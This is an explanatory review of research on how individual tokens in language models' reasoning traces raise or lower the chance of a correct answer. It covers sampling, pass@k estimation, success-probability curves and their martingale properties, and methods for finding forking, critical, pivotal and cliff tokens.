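# How intermediate reasoning tokens affect whether language model solutions succeed or fail

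## How can the same model solve a problem once and fail it the next time?

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Models that reason write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they state a final answer, and this sequence is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. When the same model attempts the same mathematics problem twice, the two traces usually differ, and sometimes only one ends in the right answer. The model's weights and the problem are the same in both attempts, so the place to look for the difference is in the tokens written before the answer.

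Researchers mostly study this question by cutting off a reasoning trace partway, having the model continue from that point many times, and counting how often it reaches the right answer. They mainly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the experiments require access to token probabilities and internal states. They mostly test mathematics problems because a program can check the answers. Both choices limit how far the results apply to the largest commercial models and to other kinds of task.

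### Sampling one token at a time

At each step, the network uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k), where S_k is the text after k steps, M is the model together with the random draw, and ⊕ means "append". The loop never deletes text, so even if the model writes that an earlier line was wrong, that line stays in the input.

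A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ).

Suppose that at temperature τ = 1 the digit "3" has a probability of 80% and "7" has 20%, so the odds are four to one. Halving the temperature to τ = 0.5 squares the odds to sixteen to one, which leaves "7" with about 6%. Raising it to τ = 2 instead reduces the odds to two to one, and "7" comes up a third of the time. At temperature zero the program always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

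Model developers generally recommend a temperature in between. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, used the recommended temperatures for seven small open models, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. Between 95% and 97% of the tokens in the traces were the model's top choice. A thousand-token trace therefore contains roughly 25 to 50 tokens that greedy decoding would not have chosen, and two attempts can diverge at any of them. When the output is computer code, the resulting difference can be as small as a renamed variable or as large as an entirely different algorithm, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026).

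### One digit, two answers

Ko and colleagues give an example from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The problem asks for the sum of the distinct prime divisors of A, where A is the sum of the positive divisors of 500. Those divisors add up to 1,092, so Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, had to factor that number. The right-hand column below follows the trace they recorded, and the left-hand column shows the same trace with the wrong digit corrected.

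| | Trace with a "3" | Trace with a "7" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared beginning | 1,092 = 2 × 2 × … | 1,092 = 2 × 2 × … |
| Next digit | 3 | 7 |
| Rest of the factorisation | × 7 × 13 | × 7 × 13 |
| Distinct primes | 2, 3, 7, 13 | 2, 7, 13 |
| Final answer | 25 (right) | 22 (wrong) |

The model makes no further mistakes after the "7". The distinct primes on that line are 2, 7 and 13, and they add up to 22. The later steps take the wrong digit as given because it is now part of their input, just like the problem statement. A continuation could still have caught the mistake by checking the product, since the factors on the right multiply to 2,548, but most continuations from that point ended in a wrong answer.

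### What happens without the randomness

At temperature zero, a model should in principle solve a given problem either every time or never. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how success changes at higher temperatures, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures from four open models. Nearly every question followed one of two curves. Either success was certain at zero and fell as the temperature rose, or it was impossible at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell. A common variant of the second curve, found among the easier questions, peaked just above zero. On these questions the greedy trace happened to be wrong, and a little randomness was enough for the model to avoid it.

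In practice, even greedy decoding does not always produce the same output twice. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding slightly changes the total, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can depend on which other requests a server processes in the same batch. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Yuan, Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, had a standard deviation of about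 9 percentage points across these combinations, and the variation disappeared when they used 32-bit arithmetic throughout.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the 16-bit number format used to run Qwen2.5-3B. The model's output changed on 82% of prompts, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 19% of prompts switched between a right and a wrong answer. Rounding error is unrelated to the mathematics of a problem, so this is strong evidence that a single arbitrary token can decide whether a solution succeeds. Still, most changes to the text did not affect whether the answer was correct.

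### How earlier tokens reach later ones

At each token position, each layer of a language model computes a vector, or list of numbers, called the hidden state. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, the transformer, whose layers each have two parts. The first, attention, compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one, then combines the "value" vectors from those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The second, a feed-forward part, transforms the result at each position separately.

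An early token can influence a later one in two ways. As visible text, it enters the bottom layer as the input for the next step. Its keys and values also stay in memory, in the key-value cache, and every later step reads them through attention. Levy and colleagues point out that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens, so the cache saves computation rather than acting as a separate memory. It can still contain much that the text does not state. For example, the vectors stored at the digit "7" depend on the whole prefix and may carry partial results that appear nowhere in the trace.

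Attention carries results forward through the text and up through the layers, never down. In a transformer, writing a token is the only way to get information from a late layer back to an early one, a point central to Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah's argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

### Why writing steps down allows longer computation

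A single pass through the network performs a limited number of sequential operations, however hard the problem is. It can perform a huge number of operations in parallel, but these help little when each step needs the result of the previous one. Repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime appears to be such a task.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth and numerical precision that answers at once can compute only functions in a class called AC⁰. These are the functions computable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones is outside this class. If the transformer first writes T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, provided its vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length. In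 the proof, each token records the output of one gate. Attention retrieves the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, and the feed-forward part computes the output. The written token then becomes input to the first layer, so later computation on it can use the network's full depth.

They also trained small transformers from scratch. One task was to compose a long series of permutations of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing one object in five, while shallow networks that had the partial compositions in their input could do the task. To test whether written steps helped simply by giving the network more to learn from, they trained a comparison group to predict the same intermediate values without receiving them as input. On the serial tasks, this group did worse than the networks with written steps. The test was somewhat artificial,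 since the researchers supplied a correct chain and measured whether the network could predict every token in it. The theorem also concerns what some setting of the weights could compute, which is very different from what training produces.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth as the longest run of basic operations a model can perform without passing through something readable, such as a written token. For one pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, their upper bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂T operations for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 operations to that bound, whereas each additional reasoning token allows another full pass. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for the newer Gemma 4 26B A4B at 256,000 tokens.

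*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that a closely related measure rises with the number of layers across open models and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The account would not hold for designs that feed hidden vectors back into the network in place of text, since these can run long computations without writing anything. For ordinary transformers, it explains why intermediate tokens can both help and harm, because the next step can build on a written result whether it is a correct "3" or a mistaken "7".

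### Measuring the chance of success

A prefix is the problem plus the trace up to a given point. A rollout is one fresh continuation from a prefix to a final answer, and resampling means drawing many rollouts from the same prefix. The success probability of a prefix is the chance that a rollout from it ends in the correct answer. Ko and colleagues estimate it as the fraction of 64 rollouts that succeed. If the true value is one half, this estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so small changes in it may be noise. The success probability depends on the model and its sampling settings as well as the prefix. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* that it can both rise and fall along a trace.

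Before the model has written anything, the success probability is the same thing as pass@1, the chance of solving the problem in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is the success probability of each attempt. With p = 5%, pass@1 is 5%, pass@8 is 34% and pass@64 is 96%. A model can therefore fail a problem nineteen times in twenty and still be almost sure to solve it somewhere in 64 tries.

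A benchmark score averages over problems, which hides how much their success rates differ. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which an early OpenAI code model, Codex, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. A benchmark of those three problems would have a pass@1 of 36% and a pass@64 of 76%, with nearly all the remaining failures on the third problem. If every problem had the average rate of 36%, pass@64 would be practically 100%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise argues that changes in benchmark scores after training reflect how success probabilities are spread over the questions.

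To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues draw n samples per problem, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), the chance that k samples chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Putting the observed success rate c/n in place of p in the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

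More recent models succeed more often on one attempt, and their success rates also rise with more attempts. *iGRPO* (2026) reports a 14-billion-parameter model that scores 66% on the 2025 AIME with one attempt, 87% with eight and 97% with 256. Ko and colleagues tested prefixes by resampling three failed AIME traces of Qwen3-8B from just before the point where the chance of success dropped sharply, and measured a pass@1 of 22% and a pass@64 of 100%. The pass@64 should be high, because their method can only pick out prefixes with an estimated chance of success of at least 18%, and 64 attempts at 18% almost never all fail.

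Pass@k can be misleading when k is very large. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) found that Mathstral-7B, another small open model, reached the right answer at least once on 68 of 90 AIME problems when given 4,096 attempts at each. However, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly would have about a 98% chance of guessing the answer at least once in 4,096 tries. With 64 tries, that chance is only 6%, so pass@64 is much better evidence that the model has some way to solve the problem. Even when one of the samples is correct, somebody still has to recognise it. A version of Codex with further training produced a correct program among 100 samples for 77.5% of problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%.

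Rollouts also take a lot of compute. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours on 1,610 traces, most of them short. Training a probe takes less. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's hidden state vectors, such as whether the attempt will end correctly. Researchers usually score such a predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one. If three correct attempts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct attempt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

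### The text, the computation and the answer

Claims about what text the model wrote, what the network computed, and whether the answer was right are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. In the factoring example, the text contains a wrong digit and the answer is wrong, but you can't tell from either why the network gave "7" the probability it did.

A model can reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on synthetic word problems for which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had no errors in grammar or arithmetic, but a step used the wrong quantities, which can go unnoticed when, for example, two different quantities both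 equal 21. This rate comes from a 124-million-parameter model on artificial problems and can't be used to predict the rate for a large model, but the distinction between errors in grammar, arithmetic and choice of quantities applies to any model.

A valid trace would not establish what the network computed. Levy and colleagues regard reasoning tokens more as stored state than as explanation. They imagine a process that adds ten to every intermediate number before writing it down and subtracts ten when reading it back. Every line of its text would be false, but its answers would be correct. Researchers can use rollouts to show that a piece of text changes the chance of a right answer, but to learn how the network used that text, they have to examine or alter its hidden states.

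## How does the chance of a correct answer change as a solution is written?

Estimating the success probability at many points along one trace gives a curve that starts at the model's ordinary success rate on the problem and ends at one if the answer is right or zero if it is wrong. The rises and falls in the curve show where the attempt became more or less likely to succeed.

### Curves on competition problems

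In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, researchers at Apple plotted such curves for six open models. At each chosen point, they sampled 128 rollouts at a temperature of 0.6. The prefix and its continuation shared a limit of 32,000 tokens, so a longer prefix left less room for the continuation. Only two of the models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B, had been trained to write long reasoning traces. With 128 rollouts at each of 20 points, plotting the curve for a single 5,000-token trace requires generating about 6.4 million tokens.

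To summarise the shapes, Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 traces for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. They kept only the correct traces, and only the problems that the model sometimes failed. They cut each trace into 20 pieces and counted four features:

- An insight is a rise of more than 40 percentage points from one piece to the next, leaving out the last two steps.
- A tangent is a fall of at least 30 points over any stretch.
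- A late spike means that the success probability was still below 5% at the second-to-last point.
- A monotonic trace never falls by more than 10 points in one step.

| Model | Monotonic | Tangent | Insight | Late spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
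| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

Only 15% to 45% of correct solutions made steady (monotonic) progress. The paper suggests that reasoning models have more erratic curves, but the table gives this little support, since both Llama models have fewer monotonic traces than Qwen3-32B. The task also matters. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 42% to 73% of correct traces from three small models were monotonic.

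Sampling noise accounts for some of the apparent falls. Near a success probability of one half, the difference between two estimates, each from 128 rollouts, has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A trace whose true success probability stayed at one half at all 20 measured positions would fail the monotonic test about two-thirds of the time. Noise is much smaller near zero and one, and it almost never produces a change of 30 or 40 percentage points by itself, so the counts of insights and tangents are more reliable than the monotonic column.

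Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured this noise by resampling two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. They drew 200 continuations for each plausible choice at every position, and up to 1,000 for two questions. The disagreement between independent estimates shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected from pure sampling noise. With enough continuations, the jagged curves became smooth, except at a few positions where the mix of answers changed abruptly, sometimes after one token. The solutions were short, so it is still unclear whether the curves for traces of many thousands of tokens are equally smooth.

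### What the text contains at the rises and falls

Some of the large changes are easy to understand. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B worked on an optimisation problem about the sides of a box. Its success probability dropped sharply when it tried the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which is a valid method but gives too weak a bound for this problem. The probability rose when the model wrote that two of the sides could be treated alike, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation.

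Other changes in the probability of success don't match what a person would find difficult. One AIME problem describes a woman who walks 9 kilometres at different speeds and stops for t minutes in a coffee shop. When a small Qwen2.5 model set up both equations and solved them for the speed, 2.5 kilometres per hour, its success probability barely changed. The probability rose sharply when the model substituted that speed back in to find t and added up the times. In another trace, the probability jumped at the word "corresponding". Bachmann and colleagues suggest that this word led the model to write out concrete values next, because without it the continuations tended to make unnecessary calculations and get the values wrong.

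A rise in the chance of a correct answer therefore marks a step that this model often misses. A stretch where the chance stays flat can still contain necessary work, such as a long multiplication that the model gets right in every rollout.

Late spikes mostly looked like lucky guesses. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long trace that made no progress and then gave the correct answer, 80. Nothing earlier in the trace led to that number, and the text presented it only as likely. When Bachmann and colleagues discounted traces whose chance of success was still below 5% just before the end, pass@k on the 2025 AIME fell considerably for the two Qwen2.5 models. The test is rough, because it would also discount a solution in which the model reaches a hard last step that it gets right one time in thirty.

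### What probability theory requires

Let p be the success probability of a prefix. Suppose the next token w has probability q(w) and leads to a new success probability p(w). The solution has to continue through one of these tokens, so

p = Σ_w q(w) p(w).

Under any fixed way of continuing a solution, the expected chance of success after the next stretch of reasoning equals the present chance. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) proves this property, which makes the success probability a martingale. If the next stretch could be expected to raise the chance of success, the present value would already include that rise.

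Correct traces are a selected group, and for them the average does go up. By Bayes' rule, a trace that ends correctly takes token w with probability q(w)p(w)/p, so tokens that lead to higher values are over-represented. The expected next value among correct traces is

Σ_w q(w) p(w)² / p = p + Var/p,

where Var is the variance of the next value over all traces. Among failed traces it is p − Var/(1−p).

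Suppose the chance of a correct answer, p, is 0.5, and the next token is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. The variance of the next value is then 0.09. Of the traces that end correctly, 80% took the better token and 20% took the worse one, so their average next value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is a rise of 0.18, which equals the variance divided by p (0.09/0.5). Failed traces average 0.32, and the average over both groups is still 0.5.

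Bachmann and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct answer, averaged over correct traces, can never fall as the solution is written. The erratic curves in their measurements don't contradict this result, although Bachmann and colleagues say they do, because the theorem is about an average and the chance can still fall in a single trace. In the example, one correct trace in five passes through the token that leads to a chance of 0.2.

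Drops as large as these tangents should be fairly common. Suppose the success probability starts at 0.5 and moves only in small steps until it reaches zero or one. Because its average must stay at 0.5, it falls to 0.2 at some point in 62.5% of traces. A fifth of those traces still end in a correct answer, which is 12.5% of all traces and a quarter of the correct ones. Tangent rates between 5% and 41% therefore need no special explanation.

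The same reasoning weakens their suggestion that the average rise reflects a gradual accumulation of evidence, because selecting only the successes is enough to produce such a rise. For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%. Among the pairs that do come up heads twice, it rises to 50% after the first toss and 100% after the second, even though no reasoning is involved.

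### How many large moves can a trace have?

For a martingale, the expected squared change in one step equals the expected increase in p². When the steps are added up, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the expected final value of p² minus its starting value. A finished trace has p = 0 or p = 1, so its p² is the same as its p, and the expected final p is the starting value p₀. This gives

E[Σ (change in p)²] = p₀ − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀).

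Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this identity in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally. They illustrate it with the two coins. If the first toss is heads, the chance of two heads goes from 1/4 to 1/2 and then to 0 or 1, and the squared changes add up to 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0 and the sum is 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4.

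Every move of size d or more adds at least d² to the sum, so the expected number of such moves is at most p₀(1 − p₀)/d². For p₀ = 0.5 and d = 0.3, this is 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8 per trace. For moves of 0.1 or more, the limit is 25. The limit applies both to single tokens, including the sharp drops that Ko and colleagues call cliff tokens, and to longer pieces of text. It is a limit on the average over all traces, so an individual trace can have more. For correct traces alone, the argument gives only the weaker limit (1 − p₀)/d², or about 5.6 here.

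These results depend on several assumptions:

- The trace has to come from the same model and sampling settings as the rollouts. They don't hold for text chosen by greedy decoding, edited by a researcher or written by another model.
- The rule for ending an attempt has to stay the same throughout, including the total token limit, and unfinished attempts have to count as wrong.
- The formulas describe true probabilities, and noise makes measured curves move more. For a trace near one half with 20 points, estimates from 128 rollouts add about 0.07 to the expected sum of squared changes. Estimates from 16 rollouts add about 0.6, more than twice the true maximum of 0.25.

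The success probability also differs from the chance that the model would be right if it had to answer immediately. Zhou and colleagues point out that two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly while their immediate answers are right 75% and 25% of the time. Stopping immediately would raise the chance of a correct answer for the first trace and lower it for the second.

They also separated the two quantities by experiment. At 90 points where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer as the correction. When they forced the model to answer immediately, only 32.2% of its answers were right. When they let it continue, 93.6% of its final answers were right, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

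### Searching for better traces and borrowing them

Bachmann and colleagues also looked for traces in which every part helps. From each prefix, they sampled several candidate continuations, estimated the success probability after each one, kept the best and repeated this until the text contained the answer. On two 2025 AIME problems, the estimated success probability rises much more steadily along these traces than along ordinary ones. This is partly because the search always keeps the candidate with the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Still, the text came from the model's own samples, so the model can produce steadier solutions. They note that with an unlimited number of candidates, the search would find a lucky guess.

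A model can also become more accurate by continuing from the beginning of another model's solution. On AIME problems, Qwen3-0.6B became noticeably more accurate when it continued from the first 20% of a trace by the much larger Qwen3-32B, and it solved problems it had previously failed. Traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B helped too, though less. Two Qwen2.5 models also improved when given the beginning of a solution by Qwen3-235B. Those solutions were the clean summaries that the large model writes after its reasoning, so 20% of one probably covers more of the solution than 20% of an exploratory trace.

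Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found much less benefit. They gave ten open models between 20% and 80% of a stronger model's trace, on problems that the weaker model had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. Models solved 20% to 35% of the problems on their own lists of hard problems, but on average 18.6% of the borrowed traces already contained the right answer. Even then, models often rejected the correct reasoning and pursued a wrong approach. On the programming problems that were hard for all ten, they solved 21% to 47%.

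The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Bachmann and colleagues measured accuracy over a whole competition, including problems that the weaker model sometimes solves by itself, while Li and Goyal removed nearly all of those. A partial trace seems to help most when the weaker model can already do the rest of the solution. The 20% result is good evidence that some steps carry over between models, but it doesn't establish a general rate for hard problems.

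### Which answer is in the lead?

When the success probability is 30%, the other 70% may all belong to one wrong answer, or it may be spread over fourteen wrong answers with 5% each. In the second case, the right answer is the most likely one, so a majority vote over many rollouts would select it.

Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, therefore tracked the probabilities of all the final answers. They tested sixteen open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters on four benchmarks: GSM8K, SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems), the algebra part of MATH, and ARC (multiple-choice science questions). Every 16 tokens they drew 16 rollouts and recorded which answer was in the lead. They then sorted the traces into four ways of succeeding and four ways of failing:

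| Where the right answer leads | If the trace's own answer is right | If the trace's own answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From start to end | Stable success | Stochastic miss |
| At the start and end, but not throughout | Detour success | Stochastic miss |
| At the end, but not at the start | Rescue | Stochastic miss |
| At the start, but not at the end | Fragile success | Escape |
| Only somewhere in between | Fragile success | Failed rescue |
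| Never | Fragile success | Never discovered |

A stochastic miss is a wrong answer sampled by chance from a final prefix where most rollouts would have been correct. In an escape, the model initially favours the right answer but shifts to a wrong one as it reasons. Benchmarks count both as wrong, although the two failures would call for different remedies.

Many researchers instead track entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer has the probability. A trace that keeps the right answer at 90% and a wrong one at 10% throughout has the same entropy curve as a trace with those two swapped, though only the first is heading for success. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues also compared real traces from different models on the same question and found that traces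 with nearly the same entropy curve often differed in which answer was most probable.

Models with similar accuracy had different mixtures of the eight types. For every measure of movement and uncertainty, traces from one model on one benchmark also varied more than the models' averages did. Some of that variation must be noise, because 16 rollouts are very few. If the true split between the right answer and a wrong one stayed at 60% to 40% throughout a 240-token trace, the wrong answer would appear to lead at about 14% of the checkpoints. In nine out of ten such traces, the right answer would seem to lose the lead at least once, and the study would miss a stable success. When one answer has 90%, such errors almost never happen, so the labels are reliable when one answer is far ahead but doubtful when the split is close.

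### Could a fresh start do as well?

People often describe a steep rise as a breakthrough, when the reasoning so far lets the model reach a solution it couldn't reach before. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested this idea by comparing attempts continued from prefixes with fresh attempts at the same problem. The experiment used 89 MATH problems and two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, giving 178 problem-model pairs, or cells. Each cell had one long trace, cut at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens. From each cut, the model made four to eight attempts to finish, each with at most 1,024 further reasoning tokens and 512 tokens for the answer.

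With a limit like that, a model can start to succeed partway through a trace simply because the remaining work has become short enough to fit. Ministral-3 seemed to have clear breakthroughs of this kind, but when Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens.

For a fair comparison, Bulut also ran attempts from scratch with limits of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. A prefix counted as having value of its own if it met three conditions: at least 75% of its continuations succeeded, this rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than that of fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens, and fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens solved the problem less than 75% of the time. Only 1 of the 178 cells met all three.

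That fraction may understate how common breakthroughs are, because many cells had little room for one. The models solved 43 cells almost from the first token and never reliably solved another 84. In 37 of the remaining 51, fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens were enough. The threshold of 50 points is also demanding with so few attempts per prefix.

Continuing was still better than starting again. Bulut examined 13 Ministral-3 traces that had reached a high success rate only at the last cut. In nine of them, the fresh attempts covered the same total number of tokens, and continuing did better in all nine, by a median of 31 points. This comparison is biased towards continuing, because the traces were selected for having successful continuations. With up to 8,192 tokens, fresh attempts reached the 75% threshold in 11 of the 13 cases, so the written reasoning mostly saved this model tokens on problems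 it could also solve from scratch.

How much this criticism applies depends on the token limit. In Bulut's experiment, an attempt from a 16-token prefix can use about 1,550 tokens in total, and one from a 4,096-token prefix can use about 5,600. Because the total grows along the trace, the martingale result does not apply, and the curve can rise simply because later attempts have more tokens. Bachmann and colleagues fixed the total at 32,000 tokens for every prefix, so the first point of each of their curves is the success rate of a fresh attempt with the same total limit. If a curve rises from 20% to 90%, continuing from the prefix has a success rate 70 percentage points higher than starting again, and a growing token limit can't explain the difference.

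Their insights still don't show that the model couldn't have solved the problem in another attempt. A model with a 20% success rate has an 89% chance of solving the problem at least once in ten fresh attempts. The steep rise shows where this attempt got past a step that most others miss, but another attempt can get past it too.

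## Which single tokens turn a solution towards failure?

A solution's probability of success can fall sharply at a single token, as it did when Llama-3.1-8B wrote "7" instead of "3" while factoring 1,092. In late 2024, three research groups published methods for finding such tokens, all within about a month. They gave the tokens different names, and their definitions are not equivalent.

### Forking, critical and pivotal tokens

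In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, where choosing another likely token leads to a different outcome. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write one greedy solution per question for 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position in a solution, they sampled 30 continuations from each token that the model gave a probability of at least 5%. They combined the final answers into a distribution for each position, weighting each answer by the probability of the text that led to it, and used a statistical model to test whether this distribution changed abruptly anywhere along the solution.

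They found at least one abrupt change in 27% of GSM8K solutions, in 43% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and in none of the solutions to a simple coin-flipping task. In one example, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model had to name an actress born on a particular date. It wrote "Mia", and nearly all continuations from there gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens look harmless, such as an opening bracket in one GSM8K problem. The most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened the bracket and $504 if it didn't, but the correct answer was 21. A forking token can therefore switch the model from one wrong answer to another, so finding one doesn't establish that it made the solution fail.

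Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, studied only failed solutions, using the base version of Llama-3-8B. They sampled 64 continuations after every token. They define the critical token as the first one after which no continuation succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% at every later position. In one example, no continuation succeeded after the model wrote "owed", but the model was much more likely to reach the right answer with "paid" in the same position.

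They found a critical token in 199 of 200 failed solutions, and the remaining solution met only the first condition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the success probability of any failed solution must reach zero by the time the model states its answer. The more informative test was to forbid the critical token and have the model choose another at the same position. About 30% of single attempts then succeeded, and more than 90% of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts.

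Lin and colleagues compared critical tokens with the errors that people had marked in the same solutions, and the two differed in 65% of the GSM8K cases and 87% of the MATH cases. In the MATH solutions, 56 critical tokens came before the marked error, so the model was already almost certain to fail before it wrote anything that a reader would mark as wrong. Another 31 came after the marked error, so the model could still have recovered for a while after its mistake. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which a solution goes wrong at one of a few early points and then continues coherently towards a wrong answer.

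Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) introduced pivotal-token search as a way to make training data. The search compares the success probability at the two ends of a stretch of text. If the probability rises or falls by at least a fixed threshold (0.2 in the report's main example), the search splits the stretch and repeats the comparison on each part, until only single tokens remain. The search takes far fewer rollouts than testing every token, but it can miss a rise and a fall that cancel out within the same stretch.

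In that example, GPT-4o began a MATH problem with a 31% chance of success. The chance rose sharply when it sampled "negative", a token with a probability of 31%, and later fell when it sampled a token with a probability of 12%. Microsoft's researchers used 529 continuations per position, so the standard error of the difference between two positions was at most 3 percentage points, and changes of 20 points are too large to be noise. Pivotal tokens aren't always mistakes. In another problem, the model could either multiply both sides of an equation by the denominators separately or cross-multiply. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied.

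### The cliff-token test

A fixed threshold of 0.2 reliably exceeds the sampling noise with 529 continuations, but less reliably with 64, so in June 2026 Ko and colleagues proposed a threshold that adapts to the noise. They collected one solution per problem from each of seven open models in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 230 problems were 100 from MATH500, all 30 from the 2025 AIME and 100 from GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems similar to GSM8K.

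The experiment used 64 rollouts at every token position. Each rollout has to complete the solution, so the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the solution's length. A 1,000-token trace requires about 32 million tokens, which explains the total of 4,047 GPU-hours.

Let p₋ be the estimated success probability just before a token and p₊ the estimate just after it. The token is a cliff if p₋ − p₊ is greater than

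0.1 + 1.645 × √[ p₋(1 − p₋)/64 + p₊(1 − p₊)/64 ].

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, and 1.645 is the usual cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Adding 0.1 makes this a test for a true fall of more than 10 percentage points, rather than any fall at all.

For a fall from 0.69 to 0.34, the two terms under the root are 0.69 × 0.31/64 = 0.0033 and 0.34 × 0.66/64 = 0.0035, which gives a standard error of 0.083. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.136, and adding 0.1 gives a threshold of about 0.24. The fall of 0.35 exceeds the threshold, so the token counts as a cliff. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would not count, because it is only 0.2 and its threshold is also about 0.24. The smallest fall that can count is about 0.18, as when the estimate drops from just above 0.18 to zero.

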